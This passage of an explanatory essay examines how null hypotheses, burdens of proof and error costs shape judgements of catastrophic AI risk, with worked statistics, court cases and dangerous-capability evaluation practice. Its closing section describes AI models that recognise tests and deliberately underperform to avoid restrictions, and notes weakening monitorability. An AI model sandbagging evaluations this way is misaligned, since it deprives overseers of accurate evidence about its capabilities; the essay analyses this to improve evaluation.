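# The null hypothesis and the burden of proof in judging catastrophic risk from AI

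## What a null hypothesis and a burden of proof are

In a statistical test, the null hypothesis is the claim that researchers reject only if the data count strongly enough against it. In law, a burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence and to persuade, and the side that bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. People rely on both ideas, often without naming either, when they argue about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. Direct evidence about such events is thin, so people's conclusions depend heavily on what they presume before they look at it.

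In 2026, the AI company Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos 5.1 before release to see whether it could replace the very specialised experts that a well-funded team would need to design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic concluded that it could not. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outside reviewers, found this conclusion probably right but faulted the evidence. The evidence was mostly the judgement of what may have been fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, and in one automated task the human participants had, by the reviewers' estimate, two to ten times the model's resources. Two readers could agree on all these facts and still draw different conclusions about the model. One presumes that a model is safe until somebody finds a danger, and since nobody found one, she concludes that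 this model is safe. The other presumes that a model is dangerous until somebody shows otherwise, considers a handful of expert opinions weak evidence, and concludes that nobody has shown this model to be safe.

### The parts of a test

Suppose an old chatbot gives harmful instructions in reply to 10% of a certain kind of request. Its maker has built a new chatbot and wants to know whether the new one is worse. A rate of 20% would be bad enough to stop the release. Testers send the new chatbot 50 such requests and get 7 harmful replies (14%).

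The testers' null hypothesis is that the true rate is still 10%. A null hypothesis usually claims zero effect, but it doesn't have to. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) points out that a test can target the claim that an effect has any given size, or that it is no bigger than some amount.

The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from the null's prediction as the actual one, if the null and every other assumption behind the test were true. Here it is 0.23, the probability of 7 or more harmful replies out of 50 from a chatbot whose true rate is 10%. Because the p-value is calculated by assuming the null is true, it can't also be the probability that the null is true, though people often read it that way.

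The significance level is a cut-off that the testers choose in advance, usually 0.05. They reject the null if the p-value is at or below it. Here the p-value is 0.23, so they don't reject the null. They would have needed 10 harmful replies to reject it.

Power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. If the new chatbot's true rate were 20%, the chance of 10 or more harmful replies in 50 would be about 56%. So a chatbot bad enough to stop the release would still pass this test about 44% of the time.

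A confidence interval is roughly the range of true rates that the data would not lead the testers to reject. For 7 out of 50, the 95% interval runs from about 6% to about 27%. If the assumptions hold, 95% of intervals built this way will contain the true value in the long run, but that doesn't mean this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it.

### Why keeping a null does not confirm it

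The interval includes both 10% and 20%, which suggests that the data can't rule out either rate. Suppose the testers reverse the null, presuming that the new chatbot's true rate is at least 20% and looking for evidence that it is lower. If the true rate were exactly 20%, the chance of 7 or fewer harmful replies would be 0.19. That is above 0.05, so they can't reject this null either.

The same 50 requests therefore fail to reject both "no worse than before" and "bad enough to stop the release". If failing to reject a null confirmed it, the testers would have confirmed both. The rate that fits the data best is 14%, which falls under neither null. Greenland and colleagues point out that any p-value below 1 means that some other hypothesis fits the data better than the null does.

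Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, reports that around half of scientific papers wrongly present a non-significant result as showing no effect. The vocabulary is partly to blame, because textbooks talk of "accepting" the null. *Statistical significance and its critics* recounts that Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of the theory of testing, used the word only as shorthand for not rejecting. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that misreadings of significance tests were widespread even among people with advanced statistical education.

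Several results that each fail to reject the null hypothesis don't necessarily support it, and together they can even be evidence against it. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies that each produce a p-value of 0.10. None is significant on its own, but combining them with a standard formula gives a p-value of 0.01, which is fairly strong evidence against the null.

It is still possible to get evidence that an effect is absent, or at least too small to matter. The testers have to decide beforehand on a margin, meaning the largest effect that they will still treat as harmless, and then make it their null that the true effect is bigger than that. Halsey recommends this method, the equivalence test, to biologists. (His version tests for effects in both directions; someone worried only about danger needs just one.) In the chatbot example, suppose that the testers send 200 requests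 and get 24 harmful replies, or 12%. Against the 10% null, the p-value is about 0.20, so there is still no significant sign that the new chatbot is worse. Against the 20% null it is below 0.01. The testers can now reject the claim that the chatbot is bad enough to stop the release, and they have actually learned something reassuring. It took four times as many requests. (Power against the 20% rate also went up, from 56% to about 99%.)

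In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi frame claims about AI models this way. They set a threshold rate and use a one-sided test of whether the model's true rate falls below it. They applied the method to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of a missing capability came from tests with too little statistical power to support the policy claims attached to them.

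### The parts of a burden of proof

A court can't put off its verdict forever, so it needs a rule for who loses when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. A scientist with an inconclusive result can collect more data instead.

"Burden of proof" is a slippery term, as the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), partly because it has historically covered two duties. The burden of production is the duty to offer evidence. According to *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, a plaintiff with this burden loses if nobody offers evidence that the disputed event happened, and a defendant with it loses if nobody offers evidence that the event didn't happen. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if both sides' evidence is closely balanced. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for a side to meet its burden. In most civil cases the standard is a preponderance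 of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. In criminal cases it is proof beyond reasonable doubt.

In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries the whole burden of proof. It must produce the evidence and persuade the jury of every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the jury must acquit. In *Davis v. United States* (1895), the Supreme Court threw out a murder conviction because the trial judge had told jurors to convict if the evidence about the defendant's sanity was evenly balanced. An acquittal means that the prosecution failed to meet its burden. It doesn't prove that the defendant is innocent, much as failing to reject a null hypothesis doesn't prove that the null is true.

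The standard of proof can by itself change the outcome of a case, as in *In re Winship*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1970. A New York judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The judge conceded that the evidence might not prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, but state law required only a preponderance of the evidence in juvenile cases. He sent the boy to a training school for an initial 18 months, with possible extensions up to six years in all. The Supreme Court reversed the decision and required proof beyond a reasonable doubt in such cases. Justice Harlan, concurring, observed that a court can only reach a belief about what probably happened, and that the choice of standard reflects how harmful society considers each kind of mistake.

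In *Schaffer*, the outcome depended on which side had the burden of persuasion. The parents of a Maryland boy with learning disabilities thought the school district's plan for him was inadequate and wanted the district to pay for a private school. The hearing judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district. The same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence exactly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court later put the burden back on the parents because they were the side asking for a change.

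The Court thought the parents' best argument was that a party shouldn't have to prove facts that only its opponent knows. It replied that the law already gave parents the right to see the school's records and to get an independent evaluation, at public expense if they disagreed with the school's own. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 had no comparable rights and worked from what Anthropic had published.

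The Court also remarked that very few cases end in an exact tie, so the burden seems to matter little when the standard is "more likely than not". But a higher standard widens the range of evidence that counts as inconclusive, and the side without the burden wins whenever the evidence falls in that range. In *Winship*, the evidence made the boy's guilt more likely than not, but it could still fall short of the criminal standard. Evidence about unprecedented catastrophes will rarely meet a demanding standard in either direction, so the choice of who carries the burden could settle most disputes about them before anyone examines the evidence.

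### Where the two ideas meet

A null hypothesis is part of a test, while a burden of proof is part of a dispute or a decision. A researcher can test a null hypothesis without an opponent, and a jury can apply a burden of proof without using statistics. A test's significance level is also not a measure of how certain someone should be, so rejecting a null hypothesis at the 0.05 level does not make the alternative 95% certain.

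A null hypothesis and a burden of proof both involve a default, which is what people believe or do when neither side has met its burden. People can act on a default without claiming to know that it is true. For example, Anthropic says that it "treats" its model Claude Opus 5 as having capabilities related to making known chemical and biological weapons, where "treats" refers to how the company will act.

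The burden of proof can also fall on the developer while the null hypothesis favors the developer. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), the burden of proof is on the developer or manufacturer in high-risk industries with mature risk management. Suppose a regulator adopts this rule for AI and the chatbot's maker submits the 50-request test, reporting "no significant increase in harmful replies". The maker appears to have met its burden, but the test assumed that the new chatbot was no worse and had little chance of showing otherwise. The maker also has a reason to keep the test small, since a weaker test is easier to pass. If the null were that the chatbot is dangerous, a small test would be unlikely to reject it, so the maker would have a reason to run a larger one. A regulator who assigns the burden to the developer therefore also needs to set the null.

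The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has faced this problem when deciding whether a site that once held radioactive material is clean enough to release. EPA's *The Planning Phase of the Data Life Cycle* (2000) describes both options. Scenario A presumes that the site is still above the permitted limit, so the owner needs significant evidence that it is below the limit to get it released. Scenario B presumes that the site is indistinguishable from natural background radiation, so it passes unless the survey finds significant evidence of contamination.

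Reversing the null also swaps the names of the errors. Statisticians use "Type I error" for rejecting a null that is true, and "Type II error" for keeping one that is false. What these amount to in practice depends on the null:

| Null hypothesis | Type I error: rejecting a true null | Type II error: keeping a false null |
|---|---|---|
| The system is safe | False alarm: treating a safe system as dangerous | Missed danger: treating a dangerous system as safe |
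| The system is dangerous | Missed danger: treating a dangerous system as safe | False alarm: treating a safe system as dangerous |

"False alarm" and "missed danger" are better terms for comparing tests than "Type I error" and "Type II error" because their meanings don't depend on which hypothesis is the null. The choice of null matters because the significance level limits only Type I errors. When the null is safety, a test at the 5% level limits false alarms to 5% but does not limit missed dangers. With 50 requests, the chatbot test would miss a 20% rate 44% of the time. When the null is danger, the same 5% level limits missed dangers instead.

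Low power always favours whatever the test presumed. EPA's *Evaluate the Survey Results* (2009), which applies the two scenarios to materials and equipment, warns that an underpowered survey will too often fail clean items under Scenario A and too often pass contaminated ones under Scenario B. The EPA Science Advisory Board's *Review of Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual, Revision 2* (2022) agreed with recommending Scenario B, which presumes safety, only where Scenario A is infeasible because the permitted limit is close to zero. Even then, the board wanted a check after the survey to prove that it had enough power to detect a site that should have failed.

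### Four practices in AI

Four practices apply these ideas to AI, though not always in these terms. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do harmful things. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists cyberattacks, psychological manipulation, autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge among the abilities to look for. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes its central question as whether several different sources of evidence together justify deploying the system. Precautionary regulation follows the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which lack of full proof of harm is not a reason to delay protection. Sceptical risk studies start from doubt that AI could cause an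 extreme outcome, such as human extinction, and examine whether any route people can describe would lead there.

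## How the costs of error set the burden

The EPA's two scenarios for a radioactive site use the same kind of statistics but start from different presumptions. The agency can't use statistics to decide which presumption to adopt. One long-standing answer is that the choice depends on which mistake would be worse.

### Inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the best-known version of the argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He started from the premises that scientists accept and reject hypotheses and that evidence never completely verifies one. Anyone who accepts a hypothesis must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of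 belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously put the question that way.

Carl Hempel, another philosopher, later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) recounts his view that values can never be evidence for or against a hypothesis and can only help set how much evidence is enough. So the argument doesn't justify wishful thinking. A toxicologist's dislike of a chemical company, or ownership of its shares, is not evidence about whether its product is harmful.

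Douglas argues that the same problem arises well before anyone accepts a hypothesis. Her example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a pollutant, for two years and then looked for tumours. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers three times, first for the original study, then in 1980 for the EPA and in 1990 for the paper industry, and reported different numbers of tumours each time. The seven pathologists who did the 1990 review couldn't agree on how to classify the growths, so they decided by vote.

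A pathologist who classifies every borderline growth as harmless will tend to make dioxin look safer than it is, and one who classifies them all as cancer will do the opposite. Hiding the doses from the pathologists wouldn't have fully prevented this bias, because the livers in the two higher-dose groups were visibly damaged, and most of the borderline cases were in those groups. Before regulators saw the 1990 count, which led Maine to relax its regulation, somebody had already decided which way to err. People who grade a chatbot's answers as harmful or harmless have to make similar judgments.

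### Should scientists just report the probability?

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgements, but concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for active virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate a child needs more confidence that the batch is clean than a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey. If the laboratory only declares the batch clean or not clean, it can't serve both of them, because the stricter standard would be wrong for the monkey. Jeffrey's solution was for the scientist to tell both the probability that the batch is clean and let each decide what to do.

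Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view.

Douglas answers more practically that a reported probability depends on earlier choices, such as how to classify a borderline tumour, and that the people who receive the number usually can't see those choices. She adds that the public treats scientists' statements as authoritative, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results of being wrong. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, likewise argue that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy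 advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

Isaac Levi objected on different grounds. He argued that deciding what to believe is different from deciding how to act, and that only the second requires weighing practical costs. That seems right in principle, but the two are hard to separate with AI, because people usually make claims like "this model can't help build a biological weapon" when somebody is deciding whether to release the model.

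Jeffrey's advice still seems useful to AI developers. The same model might run under supervision in a hospital or be free for anyone to download, and a single verdict of "safe" can't suit both. If developers reported a probability and explained the judgements behind it, users could apply different standards.

### Choosing the null by the worse error

In *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (1977), Jerzy Neyman defines the null hypothesis by which error the researcher considers more important to avoid. The null, which Neyman calls "the hypothesis tested", is the claim the researcher would wrongly reject by making that error. The significance level limits the probability of that error, and the researcher then looks for a test that makes the other error as unlikely as possible.

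Neyman's example is a chemical that a company wants to sell as a food additive or cosmetic. Researchers expose one group of mice to it, leave another unexposed and count the cancer deaths in each. For the manufacturer, the worse error may be to call a harmless chemical carcinogenic, so its null is that the chemical is not carcinogenic, and its test limits false alarms. For a user, the worse error is to call a carcinogen harmless, so the null is that the chemical is carcinogenic, and the test limits missed dangers. Neyman thought that ranking the errors was subjective, so neither party has made a statistical mistake.

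The user's null hypothesis also needs a margin, such as one extra cancer per thousand mice, because no experiment could rule out an arbitrarily weak carcinogen.

The manufacturer's null has a different weakness. Neyman warned that researchers who insist on a very low significance level can end up with almost no power. He said an experiment with a 1% level and 2% power, for example, wasn't worth performing. With the manufacturer's null, that experiment would miss a dangerous chemical 98% of the time. More data would make both errors less likely, but Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year cancer study with only 200 rats.

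### A threshold for restricting a system

Neyman's method requires us to judge which error is worse. If we also know how much worse it is, we can work out how probable danger must be before restriction makes sense.

Let *p* be the probability that a system is dangerous. Let *C* be the cost of restricting a system that is in fact safe, and *L* the loss from permitting one that is in fact dangerous. Measure both against the right decision, so that restricting a dangerous system or permitting a safe one costs nothing. Restricting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and permitting has an expected cost of *pL*. Restricting is better if

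*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *L*) > *C*, and therefore

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

This is an application of what Jeffrey calls the Bayes criterion, which is to choose the option with the greatest expected value.

If the two errors are equally bad (*L* = *C*), the threshold is 50%, and a regulator should restrict the system if it is more likely to be dangerous than safe. The threshold falls to 10% if *L* = 9*C* and to 1% if *L* = 99*C*. If wrongly restricting a system were nine times as bad as wrongly permitting one, the threshold would be 90%. Justice Harlan's explanation of the criminal standard of proof follows the same logic.

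A Bayesian, someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief and updates them on evidence, can do this calculation without a null hypothesis. She needs only the costs and a prior, which is the probability she assigned before seeing the evidence.

Suppose the chatbot from the previous section has a true rate of harmful replies of either 10%, which counts as safe, or 20%, which counts as dangerous. A Bayesian initially thinks there is a 10% chance it is dangerous. She then sees the first test, in which 7 of 50 replies were harmful. That result is only slightly more likely from a safe chatbot than from a dangerous one, so her probability of danger falls only to about 8%. She should permit the chatbot if *L* = 9*C*, but restrict it if *L* = 99*C*.

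The larger test, with 24 harmful replies out of 200, would change her probability of danger much more, from 10% to about 0.2%, because that result is about 60 times as likely from a safe chatbot as from a dangerous one. She should then permit the chatbot at either cost ratio. But someone who started at 50% would end up at about 1.6% and should still restrict it if *L* = 99*C*.

So a Bayesian doesn't need a rule for who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Weak evidence leaves her close to her prior, and she decides based on that and how bad each kind of error would be. People who argue about the burden of proof may be disagreeing about one of these two things. A burden of proof can still be useful as a procedure, because parties who can't agree on *p* or *L* might agree on who has to run the 200-request test.

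### Where the threshold stops helping

The first problem is that *p* may be unknown. Jeffrey reported that the most influential statisticians of his day thought that in many cases no numerical probability could be justified. For such cases, Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. Restricting can lose us at most *C* and permitting at most *L*, so minimax favours restriction whenever *L* is larger than *C*, however unlikely the danger. Jeffrey thought this extremely pessimistic, because it means acting as if nature were out to get us. He conceded that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but said we lack an account of when.

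Treating an unknown probability as a low one is also a mistake. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander coined the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the inference that because nobody can predict what AI will do, things will be fine. He was criticising the economist Tyler Cowen, who had recommended radical agnosticism about AI's long-run effects. Cowen considered every specific scenario, including extinction, a distant possibility, and he favoured going ahead. Alexander replied that total uncertainty doesn't make a disaster improbable and that, if anything, someone who knows nothing about whether a claim is true should give it a probability of around 50%.

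Alexander's 50% isn't secure either, because it depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Two outcomes, "disaster" and "no disaster", give 50% each, while ten equally mysterious outcomes give 10% each. But he is right that ignorance of the risk is no reason to assume safety. If *L* = 99*C*, going ahead makes sense only if the probability of danger is below 1%, which is a fairly precise thing to know about something nobody can predict. Cowen had a better argument available, which was that holding back would also have unpredictable consequences and that rivals such as China might go ahead anyway. That argument is about the harm restriction would do and whether it would work, and it doesn't require treating ignorance as reassurance.

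A second problem arises if *L* has no upper limit, because the threshold approaches zero as *L* grows. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, treats the loss as infinite when he replies to people who think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, is almost certainly impossible. He writes that the mathematics seems to count against them when even the tiniest probability is multiplied by the infinite value of the universe.

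Treating *L* as infinite proves too much, because any probability above zero would then justify any restriction with a finite cost, and no amount of evidence could lower the probability enough to change the answer. The same reasoning would apply to any technology that someone can imagine leading to extinction. Jeffrey noticed this pattern in Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies religious commitment.

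Restricting AI may also carry some chance of an infinite loss, since safe superintelligence might, as Yampolskiy himself writes, solve all the other threats to humanity's existence. The formula gives no answer when both sides include an infinite loss, so anyone who uses the rule has to choose finite values and defend them.

The third problem is that *C* may be very large. If AI would cure diseases or end poverty, delaying a safe system could lead to many deaths. If *L* was thought to be 99 times *C*, but *C* turns out to be ten times as large as everyone thought, the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. People who want to build AI quickly and people who want to stop can therefore agree on the probability of danger and still disagree about what to do. *C* also depends on the restriction. It is much smaller for a two-month delay for more testing than for a ban, so it can make sense to delay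 a system at a probability of danger that wouldn't justify banning it.

The formula also ignores who bears the losses from each error. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, objects to weighing total risks against total benefits because this lets a large enough gain for one person justify endangering someone else. A polluting factory may benefit a country overall while its neighbours take on all the health risk and get little of the money. Hansson thinks people have a right not to be exposed to such risks, and that this right should normally give way only when exposure is in their own interest. That would put a heavy burden on an AI developer whose customers get the benefits while everyone shares the danger. Applied strictly, the right might also rule out much ordinary technology.

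### Other reasons for placing the burden

Who holds the information also matters in setting the burden of proof, and the Supreme Court weighed this in *Schaffer*, the special-education case. An AI developer has the training records, the internal test results and the model itself. That is a good reason to require the developer to produce evidence, even if one thinks AI is probably safe.

The Court's rule that the side asking for a change bears the burden of proof is harder to apply to AI, because each side can say the other wants the change. The public sees a powerful new model as the change, while a company already free to release models will see a new licensing rule as the change.

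Reversibility gives clearer guidance. A company that wrongly holds back a safe model can release it next year. If it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the model turns out to be dangerous, it can't get back the copies people have downloaded. This favours caution while better evidence is on the way, although delay isn't fully reversible either if people die waiting for something the model would have helped to invent.

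Prior plausibility often favours those who doubt the risk. According to Hansson, scientists put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a new phenomenon exists, and the integrity of science depends on this. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) opens with the astronomer Carl Sagan's stronger demand that apocalyptic predictions meet "higher standards of evidence" than claims with lower stakes.

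Sagan's demand seems to contradict the threshold, under which higher stakes mean that *less* evidence of danger is enough. Hansson's way to reconcile them is to separate deciding what belongs in a textbook from deciding whether to protect people. It would be a strange coincidence if both decisions always needed the same amount of evidence, and he bases the precautionary principle on this difference. We could not accept that AI will kill everyone and still think the danger probable enough to justify safety tests. Sagan's demand also makes some sense as a guide to action when the proposed response is drastic, because acting on a false prediction of apocalypse would then do great harm.

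Sagan himself saw a practical difficulty with his demand. Beard and colleagues quote his remark that apocalyptic predictions can't be verified by experiment, "at least not more than once". If the standard of evidence is high enough, nobody could meet it until it was too late. Beard and colleagues also note that the exact choice of prior is usually fairly unimportant once there is evidence, but matters disproportionately for existential risks because evidence about them is so sparse. So an appeal to prior plausibility needs its own defence. "Extinction is an extraordinary claim" and "building something smarter than us is an extraordinary thing to do" both sound reasonable, but they suggest different priors.

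Yampolskiy puts the burden on developers. He argues that AI is like any other product, so its makers should have to show that it is safe. He also points to their conflict of interest and compares them to the tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were harmless.

The product analogy is a reasonable basis for making developers produce evidence, but the standard of proof that Yampolskiy attaches to it is a problem. He wants developers to show that their AI will be safe regardless of its capability, what it learns, where people use it or for how long. He admits that this is a very high standard, comparable to proving that a particular pit bull is safe to everyone, and says that the best we can hope for is to show some non-zero probability of safe behaviour. If nobody can meet the standard, then placing the burden on developers guarantees that they all fail. Someone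 who wants that result should argue for it directly, by defending the values of *p*, *C* and *L* that would justify it.

### What to ask about "no evidence of risk"

In 1966 an advisory committee to the US Food and Drug Administration reported on oral contraceptives, which were suspected of causing blood clots. It had found "no adequate scientific data, at this time, proving these compounds unsafe". A reader could easily take this to mean that the contraceptives were safe.

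*Increasing Public Participation in Controversies Involving Hazards* (Mayo, 1985) proposed two rules to help ordinary people interpret a study that finds no significant increase in harm. Both depend on how often the study would find so small a difference if the true increase were as large as some amount the reader cares about. If it would often do so, the study is poor evidence that the increase is below that amount, and if it would rarely do so, the study is good evidence.

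Mayo compares this to weighing yourself. A scale stuck at 125 pounds will never show that you have gained weight. A working scale that reads in whole pounds may miss a gain of half a pound, but it would almost certainly show a gain of five. Your choice of which gains to care about doesn't change what a particular scale can detect. Mayo therefore accepts that values influence which test people choose, but denies that the meaning of the result also depends on them.

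Her main example is a trial in Puerto Rico that followed about 10,000 women from 1961 to 1969. Researchers randomly assigned half to the pill and half to another contraceptive. Nine women on the pill developed a clotting disease, compared with eight in the other group. If the pill had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 40% of the time, so the researchers reported no significant difference in risk.

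Suppose the pill really caused two extra cases per 10,000 women. By Mayo's calculation, the trial would still have produced a difference this small about half the time, so it was poor evidence against an increase of that size. It was good evidence against an increase of two cases per *thousand* women, because so small a difference would then have appeared only about 2% of the time. Ruling out even one extra case per 10,000 would have required about a million women in each group.

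Some harms are almost impossible to detect for this reason. Hansson imagines a chemical that gives a rare liver cancer to 5 out of 1,000 exposed people. Doctors would notice, because almost nobody else gets that cancer. Another chemical raises the rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%, which is also 5 extra cases per 1,000 people, but those would go unnoticed among the about 100 cases that would have happened anyway. "No evidence of risk" could be an accurate report on the second chemical even though it harms as many people as the first.

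Mayo's question also applies to the 50-request chatbot test, which couldn't rule out a true rate of 20%. If the true rate were 25%, the test would produce 7 or fewer harmful replies a little less than 5% of the time, so the result is fairly good evidence that the rate is below 25%. That isn't good enough for a buyer who considers 20% unacceptable.

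## Tests that look for dangerous capabilities

When AI developers release a model, they run dangerous-capability evaluations, which often find nothing. This is their version of "no evidence of risk", and Mayo's question about the contraceptive trial applies here too: how likely was the test to find the danger if it existed? People have argued since at least 2023 about what a developer should be allowed to do when nobody knows the answer.

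### From a threat to a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes such an evaluation in unusual detail. The policy lists Capability Thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. One threshold, CBRN-3, concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them.

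Testers begin with a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm, by what route, and what currently stops them. The experts Anthropic consulted about such weapons described routes that take a lot of knowledge and skill, often fail, and frequently have at least one bottleneck. A model is dangerous if it gets people through the bottlenecks. Anthropic also has to argue that it hasn't overlooked another route that carries substantial risk, which is hard to do convincingly because it can't list the routes it hasn't thought of.

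Testers can't have volunteers build a weapon, so they use proxy tasks for the difficult steps, such as answering expert questions or planning how to acquire a virus. These proxies can overstate or understate the danger. A model might answer written questions well but be little use to a beginner in a laboratory, or it might fail a contrived exercise but still be able to help someone build a weapon.

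The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the most the model can do. A refusal to answer doesn't show that the model lacks the capability. Anthropic's policy requires it to test versions without safety training, because attackers might bypass the safeguards or steal the model. It also has to consider what a realistic attacker could add, including expert prompting, further training, and software that lets the model use tools.

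The testers have a score, but the threshold is written in words, so somebody has to decide what score would amount to "significantly help". At Anthropic, staff write up the case in a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide.

Two people with opposite presumptions, like the two readers of the Mythos 5.1 review, could run all these tests in the same way and get the same score. If the model did well on the harmful tasks, both would want to restrict it. Their presumptions would lead them to different decisions only if it did badly. The one who presumes safety would then release it, while the other would still want to know whether the tests could have missed a dangerous capability.

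If a company can release a model whenever tests find no dangerous capabilities, it has the same reason to put too little effort into elicitation that the chatbot maker had to keep its test small.

### Finding a capability and ruling one out

If a model breaks into a test network once, it can break into that network, however often it fails elsewhere. Evaluators call this ruling a capability in. Ruling one out is much harder, because a model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it badly, given it too little time, or set up the task incorrectly.

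A model that passes a test has proved only that it can do the test task. If that task is easier than the dangerous task it stands in for, or if the answers leaked into the model's training data, a harmless model can look dangerous.

Suppose that 20% of new models are dangerous and that a test wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. The test flags 40 of the safe models and clears the other 760.

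If the test catches 80% of dangerous models, it misses 40 of them, so 5% of the 800 models it clears are dangerous. If it catches only 30%, it misses 140, so about 16% of the 900 models it clears are dangerous.

So a clean result from the better test reduces the probability of danger from 20% to 5%, while a clean result from the weaker test hardly changes it. The developer could truthfully report "we found no dangerous capabilities" in both cases. The weaker test is much more informative when it finds something. It flags 100 models, 60 of them dangerous, so a positive result raises the probability from 20% to 60%.

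Whether 5% is low enough depends on how much worse it is to permit a dangerous model than to restrict a safe one. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold for restriction is 10%, and only the developer with the better test may release its model. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%, and neither developer may release its model. A test would then have to catch more than 96% of dangerous models for a clean result to justify release.

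Running several weak tests may help little, because they may all miss a dangerous model for the same reason, for instance because nobody has found the right way to prompt it. If a model passed three independent tests that each catch 30% of dangerous models, the probability of danger would fall to about 9%. If the tests all miss the same models, the second and third add nothing, and the probability stays at about 16%, as it was after the first test.

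Mayo's later work developed her rules for reading a study into the idea of a severe test, which would very probably have shown a claim to be false if it were false. The claim "This model can't help a beginner make a biological weapon" has passed a severe test only if the testers would almost certainly have got such help from a model able to give it. A dangerous model would pass the weaker test 70% of the time, so that test isn't severe, and on Mayo's view passing it is poor evidence of safety. A Bayesian would still slightly lower her probability that the model is dangerous. The advantage of Mayo's approach is that people who disagree about the initial 20% can still agree that a test was too weak.

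Testers rarely know what share of dangerous models their test would catch. The 80% and 30% above are invented. To measure the real share, testers would need models already known to be dangerous, or at least models deliberately trained to have a hidden ability. Without them, testers have to argue from how the test works. Anthropic's policy requires some of this argument, since staff have to explain why a test came out as it did and check that the result reflects the model's ability and not a flaw in the test.

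Testers can also make a dangerous capability easier to rule out by testing for something less demanding. Anthropic set one of its thresholds at the point where a model could replace a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Simulating that whole job would be hard, so Anthropic first tested whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. A model that can't do those tasks presumably can't do the job. This works well until models start to pass the easier test. A pass doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because many harmless models could pass too.

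### When a model suspects a test

These tests assume that the model is trying to do well. Recent models sometimes write in their reasoning, before acting, that they may be in a test. A model that suspects this might behave better than it otherwise would, or deliberately do badly on a task where success would lead to restrictions.

Suppose that half of the dangerous models the better test would have caught instead recognise the test and fail on purpose. The test then catches 40% of dangerous models instead of 80%, and the probability that a model is dangerous despite a clean result rises from 5% to 14%. The score would not reveal this change. Success at a dangerous task is less vulnerable to deception, because a model can't pretend to have broken into a network. Test awareness therefore widens the gap between how reliably a test can show that a capability is present and how reliably it can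 show that one is absent.

A model that suspects it is being tested may still try its best, so suspicion alone doesn't prove that it held back. Testers can look for signs of holding back in the model's written reasoning, or train the model further on the task to see whether its score jumps. Checking the written reasoning may be getting less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

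Some AI safety researchers think that it could be harder to detect deception in a finished model than to avoid training a deceptive one, because detection requires outwitting a capable adversary and designing the training might not. If they are right, a regulator should not rely on test results alone, but should also consider how the developer trained the model.

### The dispute over the default

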